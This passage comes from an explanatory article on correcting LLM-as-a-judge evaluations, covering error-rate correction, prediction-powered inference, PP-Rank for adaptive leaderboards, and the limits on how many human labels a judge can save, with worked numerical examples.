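The error-rate correction works even if the labelled set and the test set contain different shares of good answers, provided the judge makes each kind of mistake equally often on both. For example, a researcher can measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on a set of answers where people approved 30%, then use them to correct the result for a chatbot with a true rate of 60%. Under that condition, researchers could label one set of answers and reuse it for every new chatbot.

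If the judge favours one chatbot's style, its error rates may not be the same for both chatbots, as this correction assumes. Suppose the judge favours chatbot X's style, and a researcher measures its error rates on chatbot Y's answers and applies them to both chatbots in the table. The judge will approve more of X's good answers, and more of X's bad answers, than those rates predict.

| | People approve | Sensitivity | Specificity | Judge approves | After shared correction |
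|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 55% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 70% | 67% |
| Chatbot Y | 60% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 66% | 60% |

People prefer Y's answers by five points, but the raw verdicts put X about four points ahead. The correction widens this false lead to seven points because it divides the whole gap by 0.6, including the part that comes from the judge's bias.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On mathematics, Gemma 4 31B had a similar *J* for both models (0.64 and 0.67). On biology, its *J* was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's, while Mistral Large's was 0.09 and 0.38. A comparison that used one set of error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence.

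*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge can reverse a ranking simply by being less capable than the models it marks, even if it favours no particular style. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models against its own answers. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more. Model B gets those 85 right and another five. The judge counts each extra correct answer as a mistake, so it gives A 95 points and B 90, although their true scores are 85 and 90.

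Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. A clear difference is a useful warning sign, but equal values do not make it safe to share a correction between chatbots. If the judge's specificity for chatbot X were 0.65, its *J* would be 0.60 for both chatbots, yet the shared correction would still put X ahead, by 63% to 60%. The check also requires labels for every chatbot, which cancels much of the labelling effort saved by sharing.

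The judge's error rates can also vary within one chatbot's answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that uneven judge performance across a test set can make results biased or unstable, and describes an extension that allows error rates to differ between groups of answers. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar approach, such as correcting short and long answers separately. Each group then needs enough labels of its own.

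### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference skips the error rates and measures the judge's average error directly:

estimate = judge's average on unlabelled answers + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on labelled answers

Suppose the judge approves 66% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On a random sample of 200 others, people approve 120 and the judge approves 132. The judge's approval rate on the sample is six percentage points too high, so the corrected rate for the 10,000 answers is 66% − 6%, or 60%. The same correction works for scores from 1 to 10.

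A tuned version controls how much the judge contributes:

estimate = human average + *λ* × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

Setting *λ* = 0 ignores the judge, and setting *λ* = 1 gives the first formula. The best *λ* depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. In large samples, the tuned estimate is never less precise than an estimate from the labels alone.

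*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the untuned version is more precise than the error-rate correction when the labelled answers are a random subset. The table applies the paper's formulas to the example, with human labels for 200 randomly chosen answers and enough judge verdicts to make their sampling error negligible. The last column shows how many human labels would give the same precision without a judge.

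| Method | Margin of error | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | 8.6 points | 125 |
| Human labels alone | 6.8 points | 200 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.8 points | 272 |
| Tuned version | 5.3 points | 325 |

The error-rate correction does worst because it doesn't use the share of labelled answers that people approved. For the same reason, it still works when the labelled set has a different share of good answers from the chatbot's full set. If people approved only 30% of the labelled answers, the judge would approve 48% of them, and prediction-powered inference would subtract the 18-point difference, giving 48% for a chatbot whose true rate is 60%. The error-rate correction would still give 60%. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice when the researcher can label a random sample of each chatbot's answers.

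### Rankings with fewer votes

*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applied prediction-powered inference to model evaluation, including rankings from pairwise comparisons. In its test on five image classifiers, the method improved the estimates about as much as having 50% more human labels would have. Dorner and colleagues reviewed this and other early applications and found that the gain rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%.

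Live leaderboards often use earlier votes to decide which chatbots to compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can invalidate the standard method. Frequently compared pairs have too much influence on the scores, and collecting more votes does not fix the problem. The paper's method, PP-Rank, weights each vote by one divided by the probability of choosing that pair, so a vote on a pair with a 2% chance of selection counts ten times as much as one on a pair with a 20% chance.

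The test of PP-Rank used ten models, 10,000 simulated votes and 30,000 further prompts that only the judge had assessed. Compared with using the votes alone, PP-Rank reduced the average squared error of the models' scores by 35.6%, roughly what 55% more votes would achieve. It recovered the exact ranking in 35.7% of trials, up from 28.6%. With a selection rule based on one that Arena described in 2025, the standard method's 90% intervals contained the true difference 17% of the time for the worst-covered pair of models, compared with 88% for PP-Rank's.

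The votes came from a model trained to score answers, not from people, so the saving on a real leaderboard could be smaller. Sargent and colleagues also prove that a judge cannot replace human votes entirely. When people's preferences are partly unpredictable, no well-behaved estimate of a pair's win rate can keep the usual precision if the chance of asking people about that pair shrinks towards zero.

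### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues asked how many human labels any such correction could save. If *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, then even with unlimited judge verdicts,

saving factor ≤ 1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

A factor of two means that 100 labels and the judge are as precise as 200 labels alone. The researchers prove that *ρ*² cannot exceed 0.5, and the factor therefore cannot exceed two, when

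0.5 ≤ judge's agreement rate ≤ evaluated model's true score

For example, suppose people approve 90 of a chatbot's 100 answers, and the judge agrees with them on 90 of the 100. If the judge rejects all ten bad answers but also ten good ones, the factor is 1.8. If it approves five bad answers and rejects five good ones, the factor is about 1.25. A judge that approves everything also reaches 90% agreement, but it saves no labels.

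The proof assumes that each verdict is yes or no, that the researcher labels a random sample, and that the correction is unbiased and does not use the content of the questions. Relaxing these assumptions did not help much in practice. When Llama 3.1 405B judged MMLU answers with probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the saving rose but stayed below a factor of two for stronger models. Splitting the questions by subject also rarely raised it above two.

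The condition on the judge's accuracy matters more. It does not hold when the evaluated model is weak, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises to four.

The condition also fails in most close contests between chatbots. A chatbot with a win rate of 50% has a "true score" of 0.5, and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The judge's agreement rate, *a*, still limits the saving. If its errors favour neither chatbot, the limit is

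saving factor ≤ 1 / [1 − (2*a* − 1)²]

This gives a factor of 1.3 for 75% agreement, 1.96 for 85% and 6.5 for 96%. On MT-Bench, excluding ties, Dorner and colleagues found that GPT-4's factor was below two for all six chatbots, though close to it for some. Newer judges may not save many more labels on questions of taste, since the best in Norman and colleagues' test also matched MT-Bench voters only about 85% of the time. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the best judge was right about 96% of the time, so a much smaller labelled sample could be enough.
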